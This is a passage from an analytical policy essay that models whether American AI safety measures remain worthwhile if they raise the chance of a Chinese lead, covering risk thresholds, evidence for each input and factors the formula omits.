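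The result also depends on how careful China would be. If q rises to 15% and a Chinese lead is no more dangerous than an American one was before the measure, the measure is worthwhile as long as H is more than 2.9 times L. That threshold rises to about seven times L if rC is 30%. If rC is above 44%, the measure fails however large H is relative to L.

Sharing safety research could change this. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Suppose a measure produced safety methods that China also adopted, reducing rC from 15% to 12%. Even if q rose to 40%, the total risk of catastrophe would fall to 9.6%, and the measure would be worthwhile if H were more than about 33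 times L.

Estimates of L should rest on the same view of AI as estimates of rU and rC. If rU and rC were ten times smaller, and the measure's effect on rU shrank in proportion, H would have to be more than 34 times L for the measure to be worthwhile in the 15% case. That threshold alone is not an argument against the measure for people who think AI is a fairly ordinary technology, because if they are right, L is also much smaller, since a Chinese lead is unlikely to bring lasting domination.

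### Which inputs have evidence

| Input | Available evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| q | Measurements of today's lead and of each side's compute | How a delay of some months changes the chance that China leads later |
| rU and rC | Expert surveys, safety tests and known failures of control | The size of both risks, and which is larger |
| The cut in rU | Very little | How much a given measure would reduce the risk |
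| L | China's record at home and abroad, and the history of other technologies | Whether a lead would last, and how China would use it |
| H | The number of people whom a catastrophe could kill | How much future generations count, and how domination compares with extinction |

The evidence on q is the best of these, but it describes only the present. Analysts can estimate that a measure would delay the United States by a month, but they cannot tell from any of the estimates of the lead whether a month's delay would raise q by one percentage point or by ten. That depends on when self-improvement takes off, if it ever does. Testing rules that cause delays of only days would probably raise q by almost nothing, so even a modest safety benefit would justify them.

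The surveys show that many experts take the danger seriously, but we can't derive rU or rC from the results. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or more. AI that seeks power might still fail to get it, so the chance of catastrophe could be much lower. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found that the evidence did not justify extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

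Whether rC is higher than rU is also uncertain. Chinese models have done worse than American ones in tests of protection against misuse, but the most serious known failures of control have happened at American companies. The starting figures therefore favor the China objection in a way that the evidence only partly supports.

### What the test leaves out

The formula assigns the risk of catastrophe entirely to the leader, although the country in second place could also lose control of its AI. If China's developers are dangerous even when they are behind, American safety measures remove less of the total risk than the test suggests. Losing the lead also adds less risk, because China's developers already posed some of it.

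The test also leaves out how close the two countries are. A measure that cut the American lead from six months to one might hardly change who was ahead at the critical moment, but it could frighten both sides into taking fewer precautions. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful when everyone's capabilities are known. The formula also omits the risk of a war over Taiwan or an attack on data centres, which either side could increase by trying to secure the lead.

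Triolo complains that American policy concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI and neglects its benefits to medicine and climate science. The test neglects them too. If a slowdown delayed a cure by a year, people who might have lived would die, and those deaths would count against the measure even without competition from China. Redirecting effort towards reliable medical AI might bring some of those benefits sooner.

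Finally, the formula treats L and H as fixed, but people could reduce some of the harm after it began. If China took the lead by a few months and progress remained gradual, the United States could relax its limits and use its larger supply of chips to catch up, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
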